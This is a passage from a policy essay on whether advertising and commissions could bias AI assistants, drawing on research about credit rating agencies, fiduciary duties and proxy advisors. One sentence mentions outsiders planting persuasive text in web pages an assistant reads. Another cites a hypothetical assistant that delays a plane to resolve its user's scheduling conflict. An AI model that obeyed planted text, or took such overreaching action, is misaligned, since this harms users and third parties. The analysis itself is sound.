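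OpenAI has already made a smaller change, to how ads compete. During the February test, it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Under the present auction, a less relevant ad can win with a higher bid. In the example above, A would beat B by bidding more than $6, although its ad fits the conversation only half as well. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had described the earlier rule as part of a test and not as a principle, but the change shows that users need to know which statements OpenAI means to keep.

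The promise of an ad-free plan leaves OpenAI similar room for change. It guarantees that some paid plan will have no ads, but not that today's ad-free plans will stay that way or that the price will stay the same. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI left open the possibility of extending ads to other paid tiers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also changed course on whether to run ads at all. In 2024 he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026).

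Revenue targets add to the pressure. OpenAI said in April that it expected to make $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches $1 billion ad milestone*. Even if ads had earned at August's rate from launch through December, they would bring in about $900 million. Being that far behind its forecast gives OpenAI good reason to look for more valuable things to sell to advertisers.

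On the podcast, the host asked Awan what would keep the model separate from the ads in ten years, when a whole division of OpenAI would be responsible for ad revenue. "We are in the business of trust," Awan replied. He argued that people can use a search engine for a single query without trusting it much, but a personal assistant is useful only if they are willing to share their most important information with it. On this view, letting advertisers influence the answers would damage the main product for the sake of a side business. Awan added that OpenAI also has subscriptions and business customers, so its incentives differ from those of a company that depends on ads. The launch announcement also distinguishes what may change from what may not, and lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true".

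This is a good reason to expect OpenAI to avoid any change that users would notice and resent, especially while ads bring in so little of its revenue. It offers less protection against a slow decline that nobody can see. OpenAI reported in March that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures remained strong, but it gave no figures either time. Even excellent figures would not rule out such a decline, because people go on trusting an assistant whose answers have become slightly worse if they can't tell.

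## The case for legal duties and independent checks

People who use ChatGPT can't check whether OpenAI keeps its promises about advertising, and OpenAI can change those promises. Supporters of legal duties see a similar weakness in any arrangement that depends on the company's goodwill, including one where users pay. They think every source of money creates some conflict of interest, so advisers must be bound by rules that keep them honest no matter who pays.

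Medicine shows why changing the payer may not be enough. A surgeon paid for each operation has a reason to operate too often, and one on a fixed salary has a reason to operate too little. Neither arrangement removes the conflict, so the law also holds surgeons to a duty to their patients.

AI companies have the same problem. A subscription gives a company a reason to please its users, even when the truth would serve them better. A company can also favour its own products without taking money from anyone else, which Qiu and Mei call self-preferencing. They distinguish this from paid advertising and from steering by outsiders, who plant persuasive text in the web pages that an assistant reads. Refusing ads doesn't stop a company from favouring its own products, or outsiders from planting text.

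Competition might reward honest assistants, but in *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) doubt that it would be enough. They point out that consumers have often preferred speed, ease of use or a low price to privacy and transparency, and may not notice what they are missing until it is hard to change. They are almost as doubtful about voluntary industry codes, which critics often find half-hearted.

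### Letting a board choose the rating agency

Under independent assignment, the issuer still pays for its rating but a third party chooses the agency. Senator Al Franken proposed this in May 2010 for structured bonds, which banks create by pooling loans such as mortgages and selling claims on the pool. His amendment to that year's financial reform bill would have instructed the SEC to set up a self-regulatory organisation to assign agencies for initial ratings (Congressional Record, 2010).

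Franken wanted to end ratings shopping, in which banks chose who rated their products. He said this led agencies to give "undeserved top ratings" to risky products. According to HousingWire's *Dodd Bill Amendment Will Assign Credit Rating Agencies Deals*, he told the Senate that the conflict of interest had cost American investors and pensioners billions of dollars.

The Franken amendment gave the SEC 180 days after enactment to create a Credit Rating Agency Board. Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board* explains that issuers seeking an initial rating could not request a particular agency, and that the board would consider several ways of choosing one, including a lottery and a rotation. *Rating Agencies and Franken Amendment Key Questions and Answers*, from the think tank Demos, describes a board with a majority of investor representatives, which would assign work based on the accuracy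 of each agency's past ratings. Congress instead required a study, with assignment to follow unless the SEC found a better system, according to the law firm Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. A later House draft, the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, would have extended assignment to corporate issuers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that banks issue 100 structured bonds in a year and pay $100,000 for each rating. If the banks choose the agency, a lenient one might win 50 of the bonds and a strict one 30, so leniency earns an extra $2 million a year, ignoring the cost of the work. If a lottery assigns the bonds among four agencies instead, each can expect 25 whatever its reputation. Leniency then brings in no extra business, so c, the extra income from biased advice, falls to zero.

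A lottery also removes a reason to do good work. If a better model of mortgage defaults costs $500,000 a year, and an agency can expect 25 bonds with or without it, the model doesn't pay for itself. White's point that sound borrowers value accurate ratings suggests this would be a real loss, because those borrowers could no longer choose the agency investors trusted most. But if most issuers of structured bonds reward leniency, there is little competition on quality to lose.

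Assigning work by accuracy, as Demos describes, could restore the incentive. If the better model won the agency ten extra bonds, it would bring in $1 million and be worth buying. But accuracy is hard to measure when defaults are rare. If an agency gives its top rating to 50 bonds, each with an independent 1 percent chance of default, it has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no defaults. An agency whose top-rated bonds are twice as risky still has a 36 percent chance of seeing none. Real mortgage bonds tend to default together in a slump, so a board might have to wait years to tell the two agencies apart.

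A board could assign the people who check AI assistants' advice. A lender that wanted an assistant to consider its loans might pay for an assessment of their cost and terms, but the board would pick the assessor. The assistant's provider could still rank the assessed loans to suit itself, so it might also have to pay for an audit of its recommendations by an auditor the board chose. Users would continue to choose their own assistants, which would preserve some competition on quality.

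### A duty of loyalty

Independent assignment changes who picks the assessor, while a duty of loyalty governs how an adviser treats the person it advises. This duty comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who manage something valuable for someone else. A fiduciary must act with care and in the other person's interest, and usually may not engage in self-dealing, which means using that person's assets for the fiduciary's own benefit.

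Doctors, lawyers and accountants may not use what clients tell them against those clients. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) argues that some online companies should owe their users a similar duty, because people have to trust them with sensitive information. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) also proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that collect and process personal information.

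Without a fiduciary duty, users depend largely on a company's terms of service, which the company may reserve the right to change. The duty would apply even if the company had promised nothing. OpenAI could still revise its advertising principles, but it could not give itself permission to use people's conversations against them, unless the law let users waive the duty.

Balkin wanted a company's duties to depend on the service it provides and how much people rely on it, so Facebook would not be treated exactly like a doctor. Small companies could owe these duties as well as large ones. Because legislators and courts may find it hard to draw the lines, he also considered legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's suggestion that companies could volunteer to become information fiduciaries in return for benefits such as tax incentives or legal immunities.

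Aguirre and colleagues extend loyalty to the assistant's recommendations and actions. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts users' interests first. They say developers should eliminate clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the company money, and prominently warn users about any that remain. Developers should also reveal the system's goals, so that users or auditors can compare them with the user's own. The paper argues that disclosure alone is not enough, because companies will bury the warnings in long documents or repeat them until people stop noticing.

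The paper also proposes that the provider's income should depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. For example, a phone maker could include the assistant in the price of the phone, or a company could charge a subscription. This is close to the case for payment by users, and the paper acknowledges the same problem, that loyal assistants might go mainly to people who can afford them.

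Lawmakers could impose a duty of loyalty directly, but existing law might also help. A consumer protection agency could treat advice given under an undisclosed conflict of interest as a deceptive practice. Courts could also read a promise of loyalty into the contract between company and user, much as they read a promise of basic quality into the sale of goods.

Suppose someone tells an assistant that their rent is overdue and asks where to borrow $3,000 for a year. One lender charges 12 percent interest and another charges 18 percent but pays the assistant's provider a $60 commission. If the borrower repays everything at the end of the year, the second loan costs $180 more. A duty of loyalty would forbid the provider from recommending the second loan to earn the commission.

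Balkin's version would stop the company from using the overdue rent to pressure the borrower. It might not stop the company from ranking the expensive lender first for everyone, because that requires no personal information. Aguirre and colleagues' version would cover both.

Flights are harder, because the best one may be the cheapest, the fastest or the one that leaves after breakfast. Aguirre and colleagues would let users adjust these priorities, or have the assistant learn them from experience. They admit that courts would struggle to define a user's "best interest", and suggest treating clear disloyalty separately from uncertainty about what the user wants. An assistant is disloyal if it picks a worse flight because the airline pays its provider, but it may just have guessed wrong if it books a 6 a.m. departure for someone who hates early mornings.

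An assistant could also be too loyal. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a man who has agreed to two dinners at the same time, one with his wife and one with the secretary-general. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant should care about other people as much as its user would, and should be required to show a minimum level of care when the user has too little.

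### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The best-known critique of Balkin's proposal is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen. Pozen called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair" in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, a post on Balkin's blog.

Their central objection is that a company cannot be loyal to its users while its owners profit from exploiting them. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who benefit from addictive use and weak privacy. A real duty to users would threaten that income. If legislators limited the duty so that it never seriously threatened profits, it would achieve little. Khan and Pozen's *Symposium*, a short summary of the argument, adds that Facebook has little economic reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers. They blame Facebook's business model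 and market dominance for much of the harm, and fear that a weak duty would take the place of stronger reforms.

The legal part of this objection is weaker. Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, points out that the duties would fall on different parties. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, while the company would owe the duty to users. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to seek profit only within the law, so they could not defend a breach of the company's duty to users by saying it was profitable.

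Tuch's main example is Goldman Sachs. The bank owes fiduciary duties to customers for whom it manages over $1 trillion, while its directors owe fiduciary duties to the bank and its shareholders. When the online toy seller eToys went bankrupt, it sued Goldman over the bank's handling of its share offering. The court let eToys pursue its claim that Goldman had owed it a fiduciary duty, and did not suggest that the directors' duties prevented the bank from owing one.

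In *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Balkin agrees that Facebook has "an inherent conflict of interest with its end users" and will keep misbehaving as long as its business model rewards it. But he treats this as a reason to impose fiduciary duties, and expects that even modest ones would force business models to change. He also wants competition law to help, partly by separating ad placement from the running of the social network. He thinks competition alone would not be enough, because many smaller companies could each manipulate their users.

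Balkin does not think subscriptions solve the problem either, since a company without ads can still manipulate people or sell their data. Tuch quotes him as writing, after Khan and Pozen's critique, that the duties he proposes apply whether or not users pay. Balkin seems to have conceded more about shareholders than Tuch thinks necessary. Khan and Pozen report that in conversation he assumed directors' duties to shareholders would have to be limited in important respects.

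These replies do not answer the economic part of the objection. Tuch accepts that directors who own shares may be tempted to break the law for profit, and that a strict duty could cut off some of a company's income. He suggests raising the chance of detection or the size of the penalties, which correspond to p and L in the condition for deliberate bias.

Some of Khan and Pozen's other points apply less well to AI assistants than to Facebook. They argued that Facebook gives people access to a network rather than individual professional advice, and that it doesn't need their personal data to do so. An assistant that recommends a loan does give individual advice, and needs to know something about the borrower's finances. Because OpenAI has other income, advertisers also have less influence over it than they had over Facebook.

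### Making commercial influence testable

Courts can't enforce a duty of loyalty if nobody can tell when a company breaks it. Qiu and Mei therefore set three practical requirements for any commercial intervention, which is a change to an AI system that promotes someone's commercial interest. The intervention must also be ethically acceptable, so a company could not justify an improper influence by measuring it well.

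- **Identification:** users, auditors or regulators can find out that an intervention happened and which part of the system it affected.
- **Influence estimation:** they can work out how the answer, or the user's behaviour, would have differed without it.
- **Contestability:** users or auditors can discount the intervention, opt out of it, limit it or reverse its effects.

An AI agent looking for a flight may decide whether to search Expedia or Booking.com, and the user may never see that choice. If the agent searches only one, fares available only on the other cannot appear. Qiu and Mei consider this more serious than a search engine's bias towards its own services, because a search engine that demotes a competitor still leaves it in the results. To meet the three requirements, the provider could record which service the agent used and whether money influenced the choice. An auditor could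 then repeat the search without that influence and compare the fares, and the user could tell the agent to try the other service.

An auditor could test an assistant's loan recommendations by asking the same question many times with and without a commission arrangement. Suppose the assistant recommends a particular lender in 340 of 1,000 answers with the arrangement switched on, and in 250 of 1,000 with it switched off. The estimated influence is 34 − 25 = 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Detecting a smaller bias would take far more answers, with more than 14,000 needed in each condition to reduce the margin to one point.

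It is harder to decide what an unbiased answer would look like. Qiu and Mei treat this problem as unsolved because answers vary with chance and with the wording of the question, and a model may have biases that have nothing to do with money. They add that existing tests are better at detecting false statements than omitted alternatives. For example, an answer could describe three loans accurately but leave out a cheaper one from a credit union.

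A test that switches off the commission would also miss any bias the model had already learned. If the provider had trained it on records of which answers led to commissions, the model might favour the same lenders whether the commission was on or off. An auditor would need to examine the training as well, and a company has little reason to allow that unless the law requires it.

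## Whether payment by issuers inflates credit ratings

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid in different ways. Comparing their ratings from those years is close to what an auditor would like to do with an AI assistant suspected of being biased by money, which is to switch the payment on and off and compare the answers.

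### S&P before and after the switch

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

The comparison with Moody's matters because bonds might have become safer over those years. Suppose S&P's average rating rises from 6.0 to 6.5 on a numerical scale, while Moody's average rises from 6.2 to 6.5. Moody's has not changed how it charges, so its rise of 0.3 reflects changes in the bonds. S&P's extra rise of 0.2 needs another explanation. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

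According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Investors then accepted a yield about 0.1 percentage points lower, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Even a small rise like this can be worth much more to an issuer than the fee. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of research on the agencies, puts the typical fee for rating a $200 million ten-year bond at $80,000 to $100,000. If a slightly better rating lowers the yield on such a bond by the same 0.1 points, the issuer saves $200,000 a year for ten years. It therefore has good reason to choose a lenient agency and little reason to haggle over the fee.

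S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. If it had simply decided that its old standards were too strict, it would probably have relaxed them for all bonds. This pattern is the study's best evidence that issuer payment caused the increase.

A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, though, and S&P may have been too strict before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* examines the same switch and finds that the issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default. When they were more optimistic about a company than an investor-paid agency was, the company tended to earn higher profits later. The study attributes this to the private information that a paying issuer shares with its agency.

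Both findings can be true, because a rating can be wrong in two ways. It can be too high on average, which is bias, or it can miss in both directions, which is noise. Statisticians combine the two as

average squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance measures the noise. Suppose that an investor-paid agency has no bias but typically misses by one notch, a single step on the scale such as from A to A+. Its average squared error is 1. An issuer-paid agency rates bonds 0.3 notches too high, but its private information cuts the typical miss around that average to 0.8 notches. Its average squared error is 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73, so it is more accurate overall even though it flatters its clients. An investor who knows about the bias can subtract it and come out ahead. One who doesn't will pay slightly too much for the bonds.

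### Indian agencies and their consulting clients

Baghai and Becker used defaults to distinguish deserved ratings from inflated ones in India. In 2010 the country's securities regulator began requiring rating agencies to disclose how much of each issuer's payments was for services other than ratings, such as risk management advice. The study covers 7,083 firms from 2010 to 2015, of which only 473 ever bought such services from an agency that rated them.

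Firms that bought these services had ratings about three notches higher than other firms, after allowing for differences between industries. Most of that gap says little about bias, because large and profitable firms were more likely to buy. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. In words, their main equation is

rating = α × (firm bought services from this agency) + firm-year effect + agency-year effect + error.

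The firm-year effect controls for everything about the firm's finances that year, and the agency-year effect controls for how strict each agency was that year. α then measures the difference in ratings between an agency that sold the firm other services and one that did not. It came to about 0.3 notches in the client's favour. When Baghai and Becker left out banks and other financial firms, which accounted for 40 percent of the purchases, the difference was still about 0.25 notches.

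The difference was larger where a higher rating mattered more. Indian investment rules and contracts use AA− and BBB− as cutoffs. When agencies disagreed about a firm just below a cutoff, an agency that sold the firm other services rated it about one notch higher than an agency that didn't. Baghai and Becker treat this figure with caution because they chose these firms partly by the same ratings they were trying to explain.

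Clients that the agencies advised defaulted more often than other firms with the same rating, by about one percentage point a year, when the average default rate in the sample was 3.8 percent. For speculative-grade firms the estimated gap was 12 points, but so few of them bought services that this number is very uncertain. Clients should have defaulted less often than other firms with the same rating if the agencies had learned something good about them while advising them.

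The median client paid only 0.52 million rupees a year, roughly $7,600 at the exchange rate Baghai and Becker use. It seems unlikely that an agency would knowingly risk its reputation for so little, and they found no evidence that firms were buying ratings outright. A consulting contract may instead reflect a closer relationship with the agency, since ratings also tracked what the firm had paid the year before. Clients could also have learned how the agency's models worked and presented their accounts accordingly. In that case, investors would have received worse advice even if nobody at the agency intended any bias.

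Other studies have found favourable ratings without looking at consulting fees. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined the investments of Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments, and the gap grew with the size and length of the investment.

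There is less evidence on the fees themselves, because American agencies rarely reveal what each issuer pays. Baghai and Becker cite a study of a small sample of American bonds whose prospectuses gave the fee. It found no statistically significant link between the fee and the rating, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest one.

### Structured debt before 2008

A fraction of a notch is a small bias, and most of these studies cover ordinary companies. The worst rating failures were in structured debt, including collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the claims on a pool of debts into layers called tranches. Losses fall first on the lowest tranche and reach the top one only after wiping out everything below it, so a pool of risky debt can support a large AAA tranche as long as the debts don't all default together. According to Jeon and Lovo, about 60 percent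 of structured products had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bond issues.

The bank that arranges a CDO wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept lower yields on AAA debt. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big agencies. It compares the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have allowed in the AAA tranche with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

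The agency usually made the AAA tranche larger than its model allowed. In Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, 84 percent of the adjustments did this, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percent of the CDO's value to the tranche. The agency added most to the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, raising their AAA share from 42.6 percent to 69.4 percent. On a $500 million CDO, that would turn $134 million of lower-rated debt into AAA debt. For the fifth with the largest tranches, the agency added almost nothing.

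The agency also departed from its published standard for defaults. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang conclude that, with both departures combined, the average AAA tranche had only the protection required for a BBB rating. In their draft, they estimated the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion for the whole sample, or $94 million per CDO.

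Griffin and Tang found that features a model may overlook, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the debt, could justify an adjustment but did not explain the ones analysts made. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, whereas sound judgement should have made the ratings more reliable.

Some of the failure was probably honest error. Jeon and Lovo report that Fitch's model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and that the model would have broken down if prices fell by 2 percent. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. But an over-optimistic model does not explain why an agency so often adjusted its own model's results in the issuer's favour. Griffin and Tang had no data on what each issuer paid, so they could not test directly whether fees caused the adjustments. They also note that the SEC had examined more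 than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

Mandel defends the agencies with evidence from the same period. He combined Moody's and S&P's figures for mortgage securities and CDOs they had rated in 2006. The higher the original rating, the less often the securities had defaulted ten years later. The ratings therefore still provided useful information about relative risk, even in the markets that the crisis hit hardest.

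Ratings can rank bonds correctly and still be too high. Suppose investors expect default rates of 0.5 percent for AAA bonds, 3 percent for BBB and 20 percent for B, and the actual rates are 10, 30 and 60 percent. The ranking is correct, but AAA bonds have defaulted twenty times as often as investors expected. Mandel replies that nobody can predict how deep a slump will be, so we should judge agencies on relative risk within a sector. That is reasonable for an investor choosing between two mortgage securities. It is less useful to an investor choosing between a mortgage security and a company's bond, or to a regulator who uses ratings to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

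The same distinction applies to shopping advice. An assistant that exaggerates the quality of every pair of headphones equally will still recommend the best pair, but it may persuade someone to replace headphones that work well.

### When reputation stops working

Mandel's other defence is that agencies have a reputation to protect. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument in a mathematical model and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

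An invented example shows how an agency's mix of income affects whether it gains from inflating ratings. An agency earns $100 million a year, and inflating its ratings of complex products would raise its income from them by half for one year. It would also have a 10 percent chance of getting caught and losing three years' income, so its expected loss is 0.1 × $300 million = $30 million. If complex products bring in $20 million of its income, inflating the ratings would earn it an extra $10 million, which is less than the expected loss. If they bring in $80 million, it would earn an extra $40 million, so inflating the ratings would be profitable on average.

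A good reputation can encourage an agency to inflate ratings, because an inflated rating is worth most when investors believe it. In a model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency may rate accurately until investors trust it, then profit from that trust by inflating its ratings. As evidence, they show that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA by the three main agencies rose over eight years, even after allowing for other factors. This fits their model, but it would also fit agencies that sincerely expected house prices to keep rising.

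Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) explain in *The Credit Ratings Game* why ratings inflation should be worst in a boom. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Sophisticated investors allow for the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take the rating at face value. The agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults.

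In simplified form, an agency that has received a bad signal will inflate the rating when

F > e × d × R,

where F is the fee, e is the chance that the signal is right, d is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and R is the cost to its reputation. Take a fee of $100,000, a signal that is right 90 percent of the time and a reputational cost of $1 million. If 5 percent of bad investments default during a boom, the expected cost of inflation is 0.9 × 0.05 × $1 million = $45,000, and the agency inflates. If 30 percent default in a slump, the expected cost is $270,000, and it tells the truth.

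Trusting investors make inflating ratings more profitable, because they will pay more for a highly rated investment and the agency can then charge a higher fee for the rating. These investors need not be foolish. Bolton and colleagues give the example of pension fund managers who have little reason to spend time checking investments because their pay depends little on the results. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation also varies with the competition to hire analysts. An agency that loses its best analysts to banks during a boom may make more mistakes even if it is trying to be accurate.

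In Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer that brings an agency a lot of business has more influence over it. Structured debt fits this pattern well. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC finding that 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of a sample of subprime mortgage deals, so an agency that displeased one of them could lose many future fees. An issuer's threat to leave should be weaker in corporate bonds, where each issuer usually accounts for less of an agency's business.

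*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) presents a less pessimistic model, in which reputation can be enough to keep issuer-paid ratings sound. Which model fits depends largely on how much business an agency loses when investors stop trusting it. Jeon and Lovo point out that the major agencies remained very powerful after the crisis damaged their reputations. One explanation is that many regulations still required their ratings, so V, the future business at stake, may have been smaller than the agencies' defenders supposed.

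### How honest ratings can still mislead

Ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. According to Bolton and colleagues, Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in a model where agencies report truthfully but issuers choose which reports to publish. The noisier the agencies' information, the more an issuer can gain by shopping. Ratings of complex products should therefore be inflated most, since agencies are more likely to disagree about them.

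Suppose three honest agencies rate a bond independently, and their errors follow a bell curve around the right answer. If the issuer publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be too high on average by about 0.85 times the typical error (the standard deviation). This is about 0.17 notches for a simple bond with a typical error of 0.2 notches, and 1.7 notches for a complex one with a typical error of two notches. Investors could correct for this if they knew the issuer had asked three agencies, but they see only the published rating.

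The usual fee structure makes it easy for issuers to shop for ratings. An issuer pays one fee to learn the likely rating and a second to have the agency publish it, so it can reject an unfavourable rating before paying the second fee. Mandel replies that studies have found less shopping than one might expect, because most investors want ratings from more than one agency. He cites research on mortgage securities in which tranches rated below AAA by a single agency had much larger losses than tranches with several ratings. He also cites a study in which investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. Mählmann likewise found that investors paid less for bonds from firms that had long relationships with their rating agencies, so some investors evidently took those relationships into account.

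The CDO market does not fit this defence well. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If issuers had only been shopping for ratings, the tranches with one rating should have defaulted more often, because a single rating is more likely to be the only favourable one the issuer could find. The paper's explanation is catering, in which an agency raised its rating to match a competitor's when the competitor had made more lenient assumptions. The second rating then gave investors little extra information.

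### Competition for issuers or for investors

If agencies match each other's leniency, more competition might make ratings worse. The best-known evidence is Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), which studies Fitch's rise as a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. All three charged issuers. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, describes how Becker and Milbourn measured competition by Fitch's market share in different industries. According to Jeon and Lovo, Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P responded to Fitch by issuing higher and less informative ratings.

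Bolton and colleagues model how this could happen. A second agency gives investors more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. In many versions of the model, investors and issuers combined are better off with one agency than with two. The evidence from Fitch fits the model, though Fitch might have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were already becoming less reliable for other reasons.

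Competition had a different effect in insurance. When S&P began rating insurers, it used stricter standards than A. M. Best, the agency that had dominated the market, according to a study that Jeon and Lovo cite. A new agency has to persuade people that its ratings are informative, and a strong insurer may want to pay for a high rating that weaker rivals could not get.

Competition from an agency that charges investors also seems to help. Xia (2014) found that issuer-paid ratings improved when Egan-Jones, which charged investors, covered the same companies. Issuers can't make such an agency more lenient by threatening to take their business elsewhere. If Egan-Jones downgrades a company and the issuer-paid agencies don't, investors have a reason to ask why, which raises the chance that an inflated rating is caught.

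Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness...*, found a related change in how quickly the two kinds of agency acted. Until about 2002, downgrades by Egan-Jones helped predict later downgrades by Moody's, S&P and Fitch, but not the reverse. From then until 2007, each side's downgrades helped predict the other's. Berwart and colleagues link the three agencies' improvement to new regulation and closer scrutiny after 2002, so competition from Egan-Jones is at most part of the explanation.

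The effect of competition therefore seems to depend on whether agencies are competing for issuers' fees, which gives them a reason to be lenient, or for investors' trust, which gives them a reason to be strict. An AI assistant's provider can be in either position. A provider that sells subscriptions to the public competes for users, while one that supplies models to online shops competes for the shops, which may care more about sales than about good advice.

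### Which conditions apply to AI assistants

The bias ranged from a fraction of a notch for ordinary companies to the gap between AAA and BBB for CDOs. An AI assistant with separate advertising shares some of the conditions that favoured bias, and one that a shop runs on its own website shares more.

| Condition that favoured bias in ratings | Assistant with separate ads, such as ChatGPT | Assistant run by a shop |
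|---|---|---|
| The payer wants a favourable assessment | Yes, but it buys only the space below the answer | Yes, of the products it sells |
| The income at risk of causing bias is a large share of the total | No; ads were about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 | Yes, for the shop |
| A few payers matter a great deal | Probably not, with more than 100,000 advertisers | Yes; there is one payer |
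| The payer can see the advice before choosing the adviser | Only partly; an advertiser can test answers and move its budget | Yes; the shop can test several models |
| Quality is hard to judge and failures appear late | Often | Often |
| Users take the advice at face value | Many probably do | Perhaps less, if they know who runs it |

Shopping for AI models could bias a shop's assistant even if the companies that make the models are honest. Suppose a furniture shop tries five models on its website and keeps the one that sells the most mattresses. That model may sell more partly because it explains things more clearly and partly because it tends to push expensive mattresses. The shop may never find out how much each contributed, and has little reason to ask. Like an issuer that picks the most favourable of several ratings, it has chosen a favourable adviser from a group that may have been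 honest on average.

Mathis and colleagues' model is more reassuring about ChatGPT for now, because OpenAI earns so little of its income from advertising, but it becomes less reassuring as that share grows.

An AI assistant that recommends only one pair of headphones also creates a cutoff, because the second-best pair may lose nearly all of its sales through that assistant. When two products are almost equally good, a very small bias is enough to change which one the assistant recommends. The Indian agencies favoured their consulting clients most near the cutoffs, so a test that averages over all of an assistant's recommendations could miss the cases where payment has the most influence.

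The Indian study is also the closest parallel to advertising beside an answer. Like an advertiser, a consulting client bought a separate service from the firm that assessed it. Although the Indian agencies had separated the two businesses, usually through subsidiaries and internal rules against commercial influence, clients still received higher ratings. But the agencies' analysts could find out who the clients were, at least from published disclosures. OpenAI doesn't tell the model writing an answer which ad is on the screen, so its separation may work better, as long as information about advertisers doesn't reach the model through its training.

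## Whether consulting income biases proxy advisors

Like the Indian rating agencies, ISS sells consulting to some of the companies it assesses. But investors, not companies, pay for its assessments. The companies that buy consulting may hope for favourable voting advice in return, but if ISS favoured them, it could lose the investors, who want honest advice.

### Conflicts at ISS and Glass Lewis

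ISS set up its consulting business as a separate division in 1997 and turned it into a subsidiary in 2006. The business helps companies write proposals for shareholder votes and raise their governance ratings, which ISS also produces. It brought in about 30 percent of ISS's revenue in 2013. *Corporate Shareholder Meetings* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, notes that ISS could help a company design an executive pay plan and then advise investors to vote for it. Companies might also feel that they had to buy consulting to get favorable recommendations.

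ISS told GAO that the two businesses had separate staff, buildings and databases. Companies that bought consulting signed a statement that the purchase did not guarantee them better treatment, and investors could ask ISS whether a particular company was a client. One analyst said each side of the firm could still learn who the other's clients were, because the press often reports ISS's recommendations.

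Glass Lewis doesn't sell consulting to companies, but it has had conflicts through its owners. Xinhua Finance, a Chinese financial information company, bought it in 2007, and some ten years later, according to ProMarket, it belonged to two Canadian pension investors. An owner like that may hold shares in a company that Glass Lewis assesses and want a vote there to go a certain way. Investors told GAO that both ISS and Glass Lewis had sometimes declined to make a recommendation because an owner or executive had a stake in the company.

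Charging investors creates conflicts too. An investor that subscribes to the advice may also put forward a shareholder proposal, and the advisor may want to keep that subscriber happy. Larcker and Tayan describe another theory, that an advisor might slant its recommendations to make votes closer because its advice is worth more when the result is in doubt.

GAO reported that the SEC had found no major violations when it examined proxy advisors. This is only modest reassurance, because the SEC examined only registered advisors, and Glass Lewis had withdrawn its registration in 2005. The examinations also looked at whether firms disclosed and managed their conflicts, and a firm could do both and still slightly favor its consulting clients. All the ISS subscribers GAO interviewed were satisfied with the firm's safeguards, but they too had no obvious way to check its recommendations for bias.

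### How Glass Lewis's arrival tested ISS

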